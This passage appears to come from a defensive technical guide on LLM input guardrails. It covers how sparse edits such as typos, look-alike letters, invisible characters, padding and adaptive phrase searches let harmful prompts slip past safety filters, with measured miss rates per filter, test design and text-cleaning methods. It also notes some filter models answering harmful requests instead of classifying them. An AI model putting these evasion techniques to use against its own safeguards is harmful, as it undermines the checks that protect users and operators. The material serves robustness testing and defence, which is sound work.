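Now suppose that somebody edits a share d of the words. Each edited word raises the expected number of flags by p1 − p0, so the total goes up by n × d × (p1 − p0). The boundary of detection is the density at which this increase lifts the average exactly to the cut-off. Setting the two equal and dividing by n gives:

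d = z × √(p0 × (1 − p0) / n) / (p1 − p0)

With p0 = 0.05 and p1 = 0.8, the boundary for a 25-word prompt is about 9.6%, or 2.4 edited words. For a 400-word prompt, it is about 2.4%, or 9.6 edited words. Making a prompt 16 times as long cuts the boundary share to a quarter, because chance variation in the share of flagged words is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. However, the number of edits that fit under the boundary quadruples.

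At the "smallest detectable share", the filter detects the edits only about half the time, because the average number of flags there equals the cut-off. Reliable detection takes more editing. In the 400-word prompt, 20 edited words, or 5%, would set off the alarm about 95% of the time.

### Short prompts are worse than the formula suggests

The normal curve is a rough fit for a short prompt, because flags come in whole numbers. With 25 words, the formula puts the cut-off at 3.04 flags. An alarm at three flags would go off for 12.7% of unedited prompts, according to the exact binomial distribution, which is well over the 5% that the operator wanted. The alarm has to wait for four flags, and then it goes off for 3.4%. The average reaches four flags only at about 3.7 edited words, or 14.7% of the prompt, instead of 2.4 words. These are the exact chances of an alarm at four flags:

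| Edited words out of 25 | Share edited | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 16% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 88% |

In the 400-word prompt, the exact cut-off is 28 flags instead of 27.2, which moves the boundary only from 9.6 to 10.7 edited words, so the formula is adequate at that length. For prompts of a sentence or two, using the binomial distribution directly is better.

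The 80% value for p1 may also be too high, because a spell-checker doesn't flag a typo that produces another real word, as when "have" becomes "hate" in the coffee sentence. If it flagged only half of the edited words, the formula's boundary for 25 words would rise from 9.6% to 15.9%. Checkers that use context may do better, and a later section compares ways of detecting edits.

### How often ordinary users mistype

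The 5% for p0 was an assumption. Published error rates can partly replace it, but p0 is the share of ordinary words that a checker flags, which is usually larger than the share that people mistype.

Edited prose contains very few errors. The older studies that *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) cites found errors in 0.05% to 0.2% of the words in newswire text and 1.5% to 2.5% of those in handwriting. In *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) used Grammarly, a spell-checker, to count spelling errors in English text from several sources. It found 0.21 per 100 words in news articles, 0.62 in discussions of the news and 2.18 in Reddit comments. The Reddit figure is probably too high for the site as a whole, because they selected noisy comments. All three figures are based on what Grammarly flagged, so they directly estimate p0 for that checker.

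Typing experiments give rates that are harder to compare. In *KeySense* (2026), 12 people typed on touchscreens and left 0.85% of words wrong on an ordinary keyboard and 1.20% on an experimental one. They mistyped and then corrected another 3.2% and 4.6%, respectively. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), 37,370 volunteers copied sentences on their phones with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3% per character. If the errors fell independently, they would damage about 11% of five-letter words. The true share should be lower, because errors tend to bunch and leaving out one word counts as several wrong characters.

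Errors are more common when typists don't correct them. The participants in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) couldn't fix their mistakes, and 3.9% of their keystrokes were wrong, so 65% of the sentences contained at least one error. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reviews older work in which professional typists who didn't correct their mistakes had error rates of 1.0% to 3.2%.

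None of these people was writing to a chatbot, and people seem to write less carefully to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages to human agents with messages to language model assistants. The messages to humans scored 5.3% higher for fluent grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness and formality. Rates from letters or emails may therefore be too low for prompts.

*PromptSet* (2024) is closer to the target, although its prompts come from developers' program code rather than chat users. A spell-checker flagged nearly 28,000 words in it. Removing capitalised words and words with underscores, most of them names and code, left 16,989. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33% to 40% to be real errors, or a typo in about one prompt in eight. At that rate, the checker raises 2.5 to 3 flags for every real typo. If chat users mistype 1% to 2% of their words, p0 for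 such a checker would be about 2.5% to 6%. The assumed 5% is towards the cautious end of that range.

It could be much higher for some users and some checkers. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that spell-checkers often flag "agentic", which had recently become popular. A checker with an American dictionary would flag "labour", and any plain dictionary would flag the "woooooooooooo" that Sperduti and Moreo quote as a deliberate misspelling for emphasis. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) found that words missing from a dictionary of 144,000 entries were 2 to 2.5 times as common in social media text as in newswire. According to Palin and colleagues, their share can exceed 20% on Twitter.

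The boundary moves a good deal over this range of values. All the rows below keep p1 at 0.8 and z at 1.645.

| p0 | Formula, 25 words | Exact cut-off, 25 words | Edited words needed to reach it on average | Formula, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 3 flags | 3.2 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 4 flags | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 6 flags | 5.0 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 21.9% | 9 flags | 6.7 | 5.5% |

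For short prompts, a cleaner baseline helps only a little. Cutting p0 from 5% to 2% lowers the exact requirement by just half a word, because the cut-off must be a whole number of flags.

### Some users always make more typos

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same p0, which is clearly false. In *KeySense*, the standard deviations of the error rates were 1.37 and 1.75 percentage points, larger than the averages. Some of this spread comes from the small amount of text each person typed, but people also differ in how well they type and spell.

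Variation between users matters most for long prompts. Suppose p0 averages 5% but varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A longer prompt averages out chance, but not the differences between users. The formula's boundary at 25 words barely changes, from 9.6% to about 10.1%. At 400 words it rises from 2.4% to about 4.1%, or from 10 edited words to 16, and it never falls below 3.3%, however long the prompt. If the operator keeps the old cut-off, the false alarms will fall mostly on people who consistently make more typing errors, such as those with dyslexia or those writing in a second language.

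An operator should therefore measure p0 on a sample of its own users' ordinary prompts, with the checker it plans to use, and see how much it varies between users. If users write in several languages or belong to groups with different habits, the operator should estimate p0 separately for each language or group.

### Choosing the range to test

The most dangerous edit density varies between systems, so a defender has to test a range of densities. The product of the three curves peaks at a density that depends on the filter, the main model, the kind of edit, the length of the prompt, and the person or program checking for edits.

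The test range should start at one edited word, because a filter that relies on a single word can fail there. Trying to detect the edit offers little protection at this density. In the 25-word example, one edited word raises the chance of an alarm only from 3% to 10%, and the main model will usually still interpret the request correctly. Between the ends of the range, the test needs several densities rather than a single midpoint, as filters A and B showed. It also needs both short and long prompts.

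The range should end where the main model can no longer identify what the message is about. The operator has to measure that point on their own main model, separately for each kind of edit, because damaged letters and added words affect comprehension at very different rates. The point also moves when the operator upgrades the main model. An operator who replaced Qwen3-30B with DeepSeek-Reasoner behind an unchanged guardrail would have to test text with two or three noise characters per letter, which the old model could hardly read.

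## Measuring a guardrail's robustness to edits

Published miss rates for the same filter can differ widely, even before anyone edits the prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1 of 100 harmful prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's test, but 78% of 935 harmful prompts in Young's (2025) *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Bassani and Sanchez used blatantly unsafe requests, while most of Young's prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to get a model to break its rules. A miss rate for edited text therefore means little without the rate for the same prompts before editing.

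A test that separates the effect of the edits from everything else has seven steps:

1. Fix the policy, the threshold and the exact version of the filter.
2. Collect harmful prompts, and harmless ones on related subjects.
3. Apply the same edits to both sets.
4. Repeat this at several edit densities, chosen as in the previous section.
5. Confirm that the edited prompts still mean the same thing.
6. Keep some kinds of edit away from the developers until the end.
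7. Report misses and false alarms separately, as averages over the edits, and add the share of harmful prompts that got through in at least one version.

### Settings to fix first

Tuning a filter's threshold on the test prompts makes the filter look better than it is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, therefore kept the threshold at 0.5 for yes-or-no tasks. They made an exception for Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, because it scored almost all the attacks far below 0.5. For this filter they chose a threshold meant to flag only 1% of harmless texts, but many of those texts had identical scores, and the actual false alarm rate was 4% to 5%. An operator should measure the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold instead of assuming it.

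If the filter is a language model, its instructions also need to stay the same across tests. Young tried seven prompt templates on five filters. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to find hostile instructions hidden in documents, using four wordings of the task. Depending on the wording, the model caught 11% to 93% of the hostile instructions and flagged 1.4% to 18.9% of the harmless texts.

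The tester also needs a rule for outputs that aren't verdicts. Two of the filters in Young's test answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Excluding these outputs would hide a failure.

### Pairing harmful and harmless prompts

A filter that blocks everything never misses, so a test without harmless prompts can't distinguish a good filter from a useless one. The most informative harmless prompts are close to the forbidden subject. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) matched harmful requests with harmless ones from the same field, for example fascism with the history of fascism. For the umbrella filter, "Where can I buy a cheap umbrella in central London?" could be paired with the same question about a raincoat. If the filter passes "raincoat" but blocks "raincoot", it is reacting to the misspelling.

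The rates before and after editing have to come from the same prompts. The filter that Oblakov and colleagues developed falsely flagged 1.6% of unedited harmless requests and 13.9% of edited ones, which looks like almost a ninefold increase. But the unedited set had 4,234 requests, and the team had edited only 450 of them. On those 450, the false alarm rate was already 5.3% before editing, so the edits raised it by a factor of about 2.6. (What any of these rates means in daily use also depends on how rare harmful prompts are, which is a matter for the section on thresholds.)

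### Checking that the meaning survived

If an edit makes a harmful request unintelligible, a guardrail that misses it does no harm. Testers should therefore ask both the main model and people who haven't seen the original what each edited prompt means, and separately count the prompts that neither can interpret. Bassani and Sanchez also tested requests that only hint at their subject, which they wrote by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

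Automatic editing can fail without warning. Li, Huang and colleagues used a language model to translate harmful requests into Chinese, and in the first run it silently refused to translate 43% of them. In that run, Jev, the guardrail described in the first section, seemed much more robust than the language models tested as judges. Of the requests that each had blocked in English, 8% got past Jev and 23% to 38% got past the others. With all 100 translations, the figure was between 8% and 14% for every system, and the differences were too small for a sample of this size to establish.

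Added text needs the same check. In another of the team's tests, one extra sentence narrowed the request. GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had blocked before, and Jev passed 9%. The team points out that passing such a message isn't necessarily an error, since the narrower answer may do little harm.

### Keeping some edits out of sight

A classifier may detect only the kinds of edit in its training data, and testing it on a random split of that data won't reveal this. If a developer's program generates 10,000 edited prompts and the developer randomly sets aside 1,000 for testing, the training data still contains thousands made in the same way.

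Fomin measured how much this can matter by holding out whole datasets instead of kinds of edit. He trained probes, which are small classifiers, on 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. He then measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one. When the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, AUC was 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn, AUC fell to 0.912. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

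One likely reason for the drop is that eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a text came from. A second classifier, trained to name the source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this caused the drop, and removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the results.

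The remedy is to split the test data by group, as *False Floors* (2026) does with attack families and semantic categories, and never at random across variants of one template. For sparse edits, a group is a held-out edit family, such as all insertions of stray characters, and it must be truly different from the families in training. Oblakov and colleagues tested their filter on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. An early version had trained on such text too, but the training program converted six letters differently from the test program, and the filter missed 67.5% of those harmful requests. After the team made the two programs match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Because they changed several things at once, the six letters may not explain the whole improvement. The 12.5% is also no longer a held-out result, because the team had adjusted the training to fit the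 test. The finished filter's highest miss rate, 30.7%, was on informal rewriting, which the team had kept out of training.

A near-perfect held-out score also warrants some suspicion. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training and raised no false alarms. The task was different, spotting attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and there were only four families. This score can mean that the detector generalises well or that the four families have a lot in common.

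Developers also fit a filter to its test sets by using them repeatedly to decide what to change. Oblakov and colleagues kept one set unused until the filter was final, then ran the filter on it once. The filter missed 9.0% of the 156 attacks in that set, no worse than before. But when used to check a chatbot's replies, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in the reserved set (56%), compared with 4% and 19% in the two sets used in development.

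### One typo per keyword

Bassani and Sanchez's experiment includes most of these steps and shows why the average isn't enough. They tested 15 models, 13 of them purpose-built guardrails and two of them versions of Mistral 7B, a general model, with different instructions. The prompts were 100 unsafe requests from a public test suite and 100 safe ones. A program identified the keywords in each prompt and put one random typo in each keyword, using neighbouring keys when it needed a letter. They tested four kinds of typo and a mixture of all four. The number of typos varied with the number of keywords, so the results don't correspond to a particular edit density.

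In this table, "any typo" means that at least one of the five edited versions of a prompt got through.

| Model | Missed, unedited | Missed, by kind of typo | Missed, any typo | False alarms, unedited | False alarms, by kind of typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 6–13% | 20% | 0% | 0–2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 34–43% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 0–1% | 2% | 1% | 7–27% |
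| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 40–62% |

IBM's Granite Guardian models look almost immune to typos if only misses are counted. But the smaller one flagged about half of the safe prompts that contained typos, while none of the 11 models from other developers flagged more than 3%. When Bassani and Sanchez disguised the keywords more heavily, one method made all four Granite models flag at least 92% of the safe prompts. They concluded that these models had learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe regardless of the content. For these models, the test therefore measured a response to odd spelling more than an ability to understand misspelled text, and only the edited safe prompts revealed this.

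For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average over the five kinds of typo was 9.4%, less than half of the 20% in the "any typo" column. The average estimates the failure rate for harmful prompts with one arbitrary typo per keyword, while the higher figure is closer to the risk from someone who can try again. The "any typo" figure would have been 47%, the sum of the five rates, if each kind of typo had caused failures on different prompts, and about 39% if the failures had been independent. The actual 20% means that the failures were concentrated on the same prompts, so it would be worth looking at what those prompts have in common.

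The "any version" figure rises with the number of versions tried, so a report has to state that number. It also rises by chance if the filter doesn't always give the same answer. A judge that randomly misses 5% of harmful prompts each time would miss 23% at least once in five tries, even with no edits. When Li, Huang and colleagues resubmitted identical requests, the language model judges changed their decision in 4.8% to 8.6% of cases and Jev in 1.0%. The fair baseline is the unedited prompt, submitted as many times as there are edited versions. Chance probably doesn't explain the 20% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which never changed its answer when the same team resubmitted the same phishing emails.

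For false alarms, the average over realistic typos is a better estimate of what ordinary users experience than the worst case, because these users don't search for typos that get them blocked.

### How precise 100 prompts can be

Twenty misses in 100 prompts do not establish a miss rate of exactly 20%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. With an observed share p, n prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

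(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.2 and n = 100, the interval runs from 13.3% to 28.9%. The single miss on unedited text gives 0.2% to 5.4%. The intervals don't overlap, so the typos clearly raised the miss rate, but 100 prompts give only a rough estimate of the new rate. With 200 misses in 1,000 prompts, the interval would narrow to between 17.6% and 22.6%.

Zero misses in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, which matters for a filter that checks a million prompts a day. The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the prompts, not for whether the test prompts resemble those the filter will receive. Bassani and Sanchez warn that their models may do worse on less obvious requests. They therefore treat their experiment as a way of finding weaknesses, and caution against reading good results as proof of robustness.

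### Newer filters on edited text

The models in that experiment date from early 2025 or before. In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues published a newer comparison of 15 filters on 345 harmful Russian requests. They transformed each request in eight ways, from changing its capitalization to transliterating it. Several of these transformations alter the whole text, so the results are only partly about sparse edits. The table shows five of the filters.

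| Filter | Missed, unedited | Missed, edited | False alarms, unedited | False alarms, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 filters missed more after editing, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The three exceptions were all Llama Guard models, which missed fewer edited requests than plain ones. Their false alarms rose at the same time, most of all for Llama Guard 4, which suggests that odd text made them more suspicious in general. (The false alarm columns exaggerate the effect of editing somewhat, because the unedited set includes thousands of harmless requests that the team didn't edit.)

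The row for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the team's own product, is the least trustworthy because the model was trained on five of the eight transformations, and the team wrote the test set and used it during development. The rates are averages over the eight transformations, and there is no figure for how many requests got through in at least one version. Even so, the table shows that the problem persisted in 2026 and that both error rates are still needed to see it.

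Larger filters were not always more robust either. OpenGuardrails, which has 15 billion parameters, missed 40% of the edited requests, a higher share than most of the smaller filters did.

### Public prompts and new ones

Young tested whether filters that score well on public prompts also score well on prompts that no developer could have seen. He compared ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

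The two sets contain very different mixtures, however. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones, and a filter that lets most things through gets nearly all the harmless prompts right. Young also gives overall accuracy on harmful prompts, which makes it possible to work out approximate detection rates for each set. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so its collapse is real. Llama Guard 3 8B appears to drop too, from 51.1% to 24.8%. But it caught only about 22% of the public harmful prompts to begin with, and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Most or all of its 26-point gap comes from the mixture. (These are estimates, since the numbers of prompts in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 and not to the stated 1,445.)

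A small drop in accuracy on new prompts is not a reason to recommend a filter that scores poorly on both the original and the new prompts. Young names Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the filter that generalises best because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, but it got only 49.7% of the new prompts right. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 93%.

None of this measures robustness to typos. Young's new prompts use ordinary spelling and hide their purpose behind a business or research setting. He wrote them expecting them to succeed, and some of the labels are debatable. In one example, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing its database, a question some operators would want their chatbot to answer. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is up to 8.2 points either way. Young suspects that developers had trained on the public prompts but says he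 can't prove it, and the new prompts may simply be harder. Either explanation is a reason for operators to write some test prompts that have never been online. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, had already found that the performance of 18 defences varied considerably with the style of jailbreak, and that simple baselines could compete with many elaborate defences on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

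### Judges and classifiers under the same attack

Comparisons between filters often change several things at once. Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) used the same text and decision policy for every system. They compared Jev, five general language models acting as judges, and two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

Without any attack, Jev and the five judges caught 79% to 89% of 100 harmful requests. Jev flagged 27% of 100 harmless ones, and the judges flagged 9% to 17%. The team then tried obfuscating requests by changing their language, spelling or encoding. The Chinese translations gave the 8% to 14% mentioned above. Across the four other changes, at most 10% of the requests that Jev had blocked got through.

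These percentages count only requests that a system had blocked before the change, so they aren't miss rates. Jev had already missed 21 of the 100 requests. If 10% of the other 79 also get through, the total is about 29 misses. The percentages for the five judges should also be compared with the 4.8% to 8.6% of decisions that they changed even without obfuscation, so an 8% result for one of them may not reflect any effect of the obfuscation.

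Surrounding a request with harmless text (dilution) had hardly any effect. With 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of padding, no system let through more than 5% of the requests it had originally blocked. The team calls this result inconclusive because they had meant to compare requests near the decision boundary with requests far from it, but later discovered that their "near" group was farther away than the other group.

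The team did not run the two purpose-built classifiers on the obfuscation and dilution tests, so those results don't show whether judges withstand such changes better than classifiers. In another test, the team added one misleading sentence about an email's purpose, and Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before. Jev missed none, and the language model judges missed between 0% and 28%. The same kind of sentence made Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag an input, and its detection of hidden instructions rose from 66% to 100%. These opposite effects on two safety classifiers are a good reason to test the specific filter one intends to use, on the task it will have.

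### When the scoring is wrong

An input guardrail's verdict is usually easy to read. Testing the whole system also requires judging whether the main model refused, and that judgment can be wrong.

In *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, Maiorano (2026) removed a filter of nine regular expressions from in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash to measure how often the model refused without it. The test used 45 prompts and reworded versions of them. A substring check for fixed refusal phrases in the answers found a refusal rate of 0% in all five risk categories, while a language model acting as a judge found rates between 56% and 100%.

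The two scoring methods gave very different results, but they were applied to different answers. The substring check scored answers to the original prompts and simple paraphrases. The judge made only 125 evaluations, all of answers to more heavily reworked versions of 25 of the prompts. The reported confidence intervals imply that the two categories with 100% refusals had 5 and 10 evaluations. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model under test, and may have scored its own answers too leniently. The experiment can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the prompts.

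A substring check for refusals, like an exact-match filter, misses other wordings. If it looks for "I can't help with", it misses "Umbrellas aren't something I discuss here". It can also wrongly count an answer as a refusal when the answer opens with one and then complies. If a scorer reports 0% refusals everywhere, the tester should stop and run it on known refusals.

People should therefore label a random sample of the answers without seeing the scorer's decision. If the scorer recognises a share s of the real refusals and wrongly reports a refusal in a share f of the other answers, the true refusal rate can be estimated from the reported one:

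true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.70, f = 0.05 and a reported rate of 40%, the estimate is about 54%. The correction becomes unreliable when s is close to f, and then the tester needs a better scorer. The correction also assumes that the scorer makes the same errors on edited and plain prompts, so the labelled sample should include both.

### Testing against someone who adapts

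The edits in a fixed test set were chosen before anyone saw how the filter responds to them, whereas an attacker can submit a prompt, look at the result and decide what to try next. Suppose 5% of the edited versions of a harmful request get through. A test with one version per request would show a 5% success rate. If each version had an independent 5% chance, an attacker who tried ten would get at least one through 40% of the time, and one who tried fifty would do so 92% of the time. Real failures overlap, as they did for Llama Guard 3 8B, so random retrying gains less than that. But an attacker who uses each response to choose the next edit may do better than random retrying.

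Fixed tests also get easier over time, because developers correct the failures that the tests reveal. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe requests wrapped in one published family of jailbreak templates. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the templates but kept their logic. When a request counted as missed if any version of it got through, the models missed between 29% and 98%. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included the original wording or something similar.

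Fomin warns that even holding out whole datasets doesn't replace adaptive testing, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Li, Huang and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold. A program could add phrases from a fixed list of nine, with at most eight queries per request. It succeeded on 5 of the 50 requests with Jev and 11 with GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program saw only the decision and not the probabilities, it succeeded on 4 requests with Jev and 14 with GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the probabilities therefore did not clearly reduce the number of successes, although successful searches against Jev took more queries (a median of six instead of four). The phrases came mostly from attacks on language model judges, so the comparison favours Jev. A person free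 to make any edit would probably succeed more often than the program.

The search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost about five cents, so a basic adaptive test is hardly too expensive for an operator. The testers should be people who did not build the filter, and they should start after the developers have frozen it. They should report how many queries they made per prompt, whether they saw scores or only decisions, and how the share of prompts that got past the filter grew with the number of queries. If they find no failures, a more skilled team or one with a larger budget still might. Developers can use any failures to improve the filter, but the next version then needs a new adaptive test because it has been trained on the failures found by the old one.

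## Cleaning the text before classifying it

Canonicalisation rewrites a prompt in a standard form before the filter classifies it, and doesn't require retraining the classifier. It usually runs as a chain of small programs, each of which reverses one kind of edit. The first programs handle differences in how computers store text and can often restore the original exactly. The later ones have to guess what the writer meant, so they make more mistakes.

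### Different codes for the same character

Unicode assigns a code number to each character, but it often allows several codes for what a reader would call the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four forms for standardizing text. Two of them, NFC and NFD, merge only sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same. For example, a computer can store "Ç" as one code or as a "C" followed by a separate cedilla. NFC turns both versions into the single code, and NFD turns both into the pair. The other two forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge characters that may look different. They replace the wide letters used in East Asian fonts with ordinary ones, split the joined "fi" used in printed books into two letters, and turn a superscript 5 into a plain 5.

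A rule that misses "umbrella" in wide letters will therefore catch it after NFKC, but not after NFC. But NFKC can also change the meaning, as when "2⁵" becomes "25". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and compares them to converting text to upper or lower case, which can help a program find the core meaning but isn't always appropriate.

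All four Unicode normalization forms leave plain ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation) unchanged. They therefore don't alter most program code, but they also don't correct misspellings such as "umbrolla".

Joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised, because an accent at the start of the second may attach to a letter at the end of the first. An operator should therefore normalise the complete prompt instead of its parts, and do so again after any step that deletes characters. The normalisation software also needs updating, since it may not correctly normalise characters newer than its version of Unicode. Version 18 adds 13,047 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's draft release page, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026). The widely used ICU software library adopted that version in October, according to the Consortium's *ICU 79 Released*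 (2026). The additions include historical scripts such as Jurchen, so few of the new characters are likely to appear in ordinary prompts.

Some pipelines also delete accents. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a detector of AI-written English, where it rarely matters. In Polish, it would turn "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard).

### Look-alike letters

The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same in most fonts, but they are different characters, so normalisation doesn't merge them. To merge them, a cleaner needs a table of look-alikes, such as the Unicode Consortium's confusables.txt. According to the blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the file has about 6,565 entries and gives different results from NFKC for 31 characters. The order of the two steps therefore matters. Such a conflict can arise with the old long s, "ſ",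 which NFKC turns into "s", the letter it stands for, although it looks more like an "f".

paultendo also points out that the file is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. A program converts two strings to "skeletons", in which look-alikes share the same code, and checks whether the skeletons match. The documentation of one implementation, MetaCPAN's *Unicode::Security*, describes the skeleton as an intermediate form that isn't intended for display, storage or transmission. A written rule can use skeletons as intended, by comparing each word's skeleton with that of "umbrella" and leaving the prompt itself alone. A classifier is harder to help in this way because it needs readable text, so most pipelines replace the look-alikes directly.

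Replacing look-alike letters with Latin ones everywhere would damage text in other languages. The Russian word "сор" (litter), whose letters all have Latin look-alikes, would become "cop". A safer rule replaces foreign letters only in words whose other letters are all Latin. But it misses words made up entirely of look-alikes, and it still harms text that legitimately mixes scripts. It could turn "α-helix" into "a-helix" or alter the Cyrillic endings that Russian writers often attach to Latin brand names.

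### Invisible characters

Unicode also contains characters that take up no visible space, such as zero-width spaces and marks that control the direction of text. Mady and colleagues delete every character in Unicode's "format" category, which covers both kinds. If an edit only inserted such characters into an English word, deleting them restores the word exactly.

Several other languages need some of these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives examples with two of them, the joiner and the non-joiner, which control how neighbouring letters connect. One sequence of Persian letters means "a letter" with a non-joiner in the middle and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the name "Sri Lanka" looks wrong in Sinhala without its joiner. A cleaner that deletes all format characters would misspell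 ordinary words in these languages before the classifier receives them.

The same standard describes where software should allow the two characters. One case is a non-joiner separating letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and the others involve consonant clusters in scripts such as Malayalam and Sinhala. A cleaner could keep the characters in these contexts and delete them elsewhere, including between two Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers such as web addresses, so they don't cover everything in a chat message. Many emoji, such as those showing a family, contain joiners and need their own exception.

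### Spacing and repeated letters

A program can close the gaps in "u m b r e l l a" fairly easily. But if somebody has spaced out a whole sentence evenly, the word boundaries are lost, and the program has to choose between "umbrella stand" and "umbrellas tand". It can usually do this with a dictionary. This step should skip initials and code. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which lines belong together, so closing or shortening gaps can break the code or change what it does.

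Repeated letters are ambiguous too. Reducing every run to one letter turns "umbrella" into "umbrela", while reducing runs of three or more to two leaves "ummbrella" uncorrected. The second rule also turns "AAA batteries" into "AA batteries", which are a different size. Some pipelines convert digits back into the letters they resemble, which restores "umbr3lla" but damages "MP3". Cleaners therefore need a regularly maintained list of terms that they leave unchanged.

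### Repairing the spelling

None of the steps so far would repair "umbrolla", because every character in it is an ordinary Latin letter. Repairing it requires a spelling corrector, which is the least reliable cleaning step.

Zhu and colleagues, whose typing-error tests appeared earlier, also built a repair program that uses only the damaged text. It flags words that are rare, unlikely in their context or split into unusually many tokens, and replaces each with the most frequent known word within two edits. On text with swapped letters in 10% of the words, it restored 67% of the damaged words. A more cautious version, which allowed only one edit and left a word unchanged if it found no suitable candidate, restored 70%. The first version can pass over the closest match in favor of a more common word. For example, it won't change "broly" to "brolly", which is one edit away, because "body" is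 two edits away and much more common.

The detector also had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. This is probably the share of flagged words that were correct, not the share of correct words that it flagged. Its F1 score was 0.77 to 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged words that were really damaged) with recall (the share of damaged words that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

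If the detector wrongly flagged 22% of the 90 correct words in a 100-word text with 10 damaged words, it would raise about 20 false flags. Even if it caught all 10 damaged words, its precision would be only about 34% and its F1 about 0.50.

A much larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong on ordinary prompts, which contain fewer errors. Its F1 of about 0.79 and 23.5% share of wrong flags imply that it caught about 8 of the 10 damaged words and wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the correct ones. If these rates stayed the same, it would raise roughly three wrong flags for every right one in text with one typo per 100 words.

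A wrong flag may be harmless if the corrector finds no replacement, but names and new words are at risk of being replaced. Umbrello, a program for drawing software diagrams, is one letter away from "umbrella". A corrector that doesn't know the name could change it to "umbrella" and cause the filter to block "How do I install Umbrello?" Sood and colleagues had the same problem when their near-matching flagged the name Mike. The dictionary should include the names of products, people and places that the operator's users mention.

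Zhu and colleagues also argue that a wrong repair can do more harm than none, because it can replace a visibly broken word with a fluent one that gives no sign of the change. Mistyped numbers can't be repaired, since a wrong price still looks like a price. These errors matter less for a filter that only needs to recognise the subject. But if one misspelled word is the only evidence of the subject, a repair program of this quality would still fail to restore it about a third of the time.

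### How much cleaning recovers

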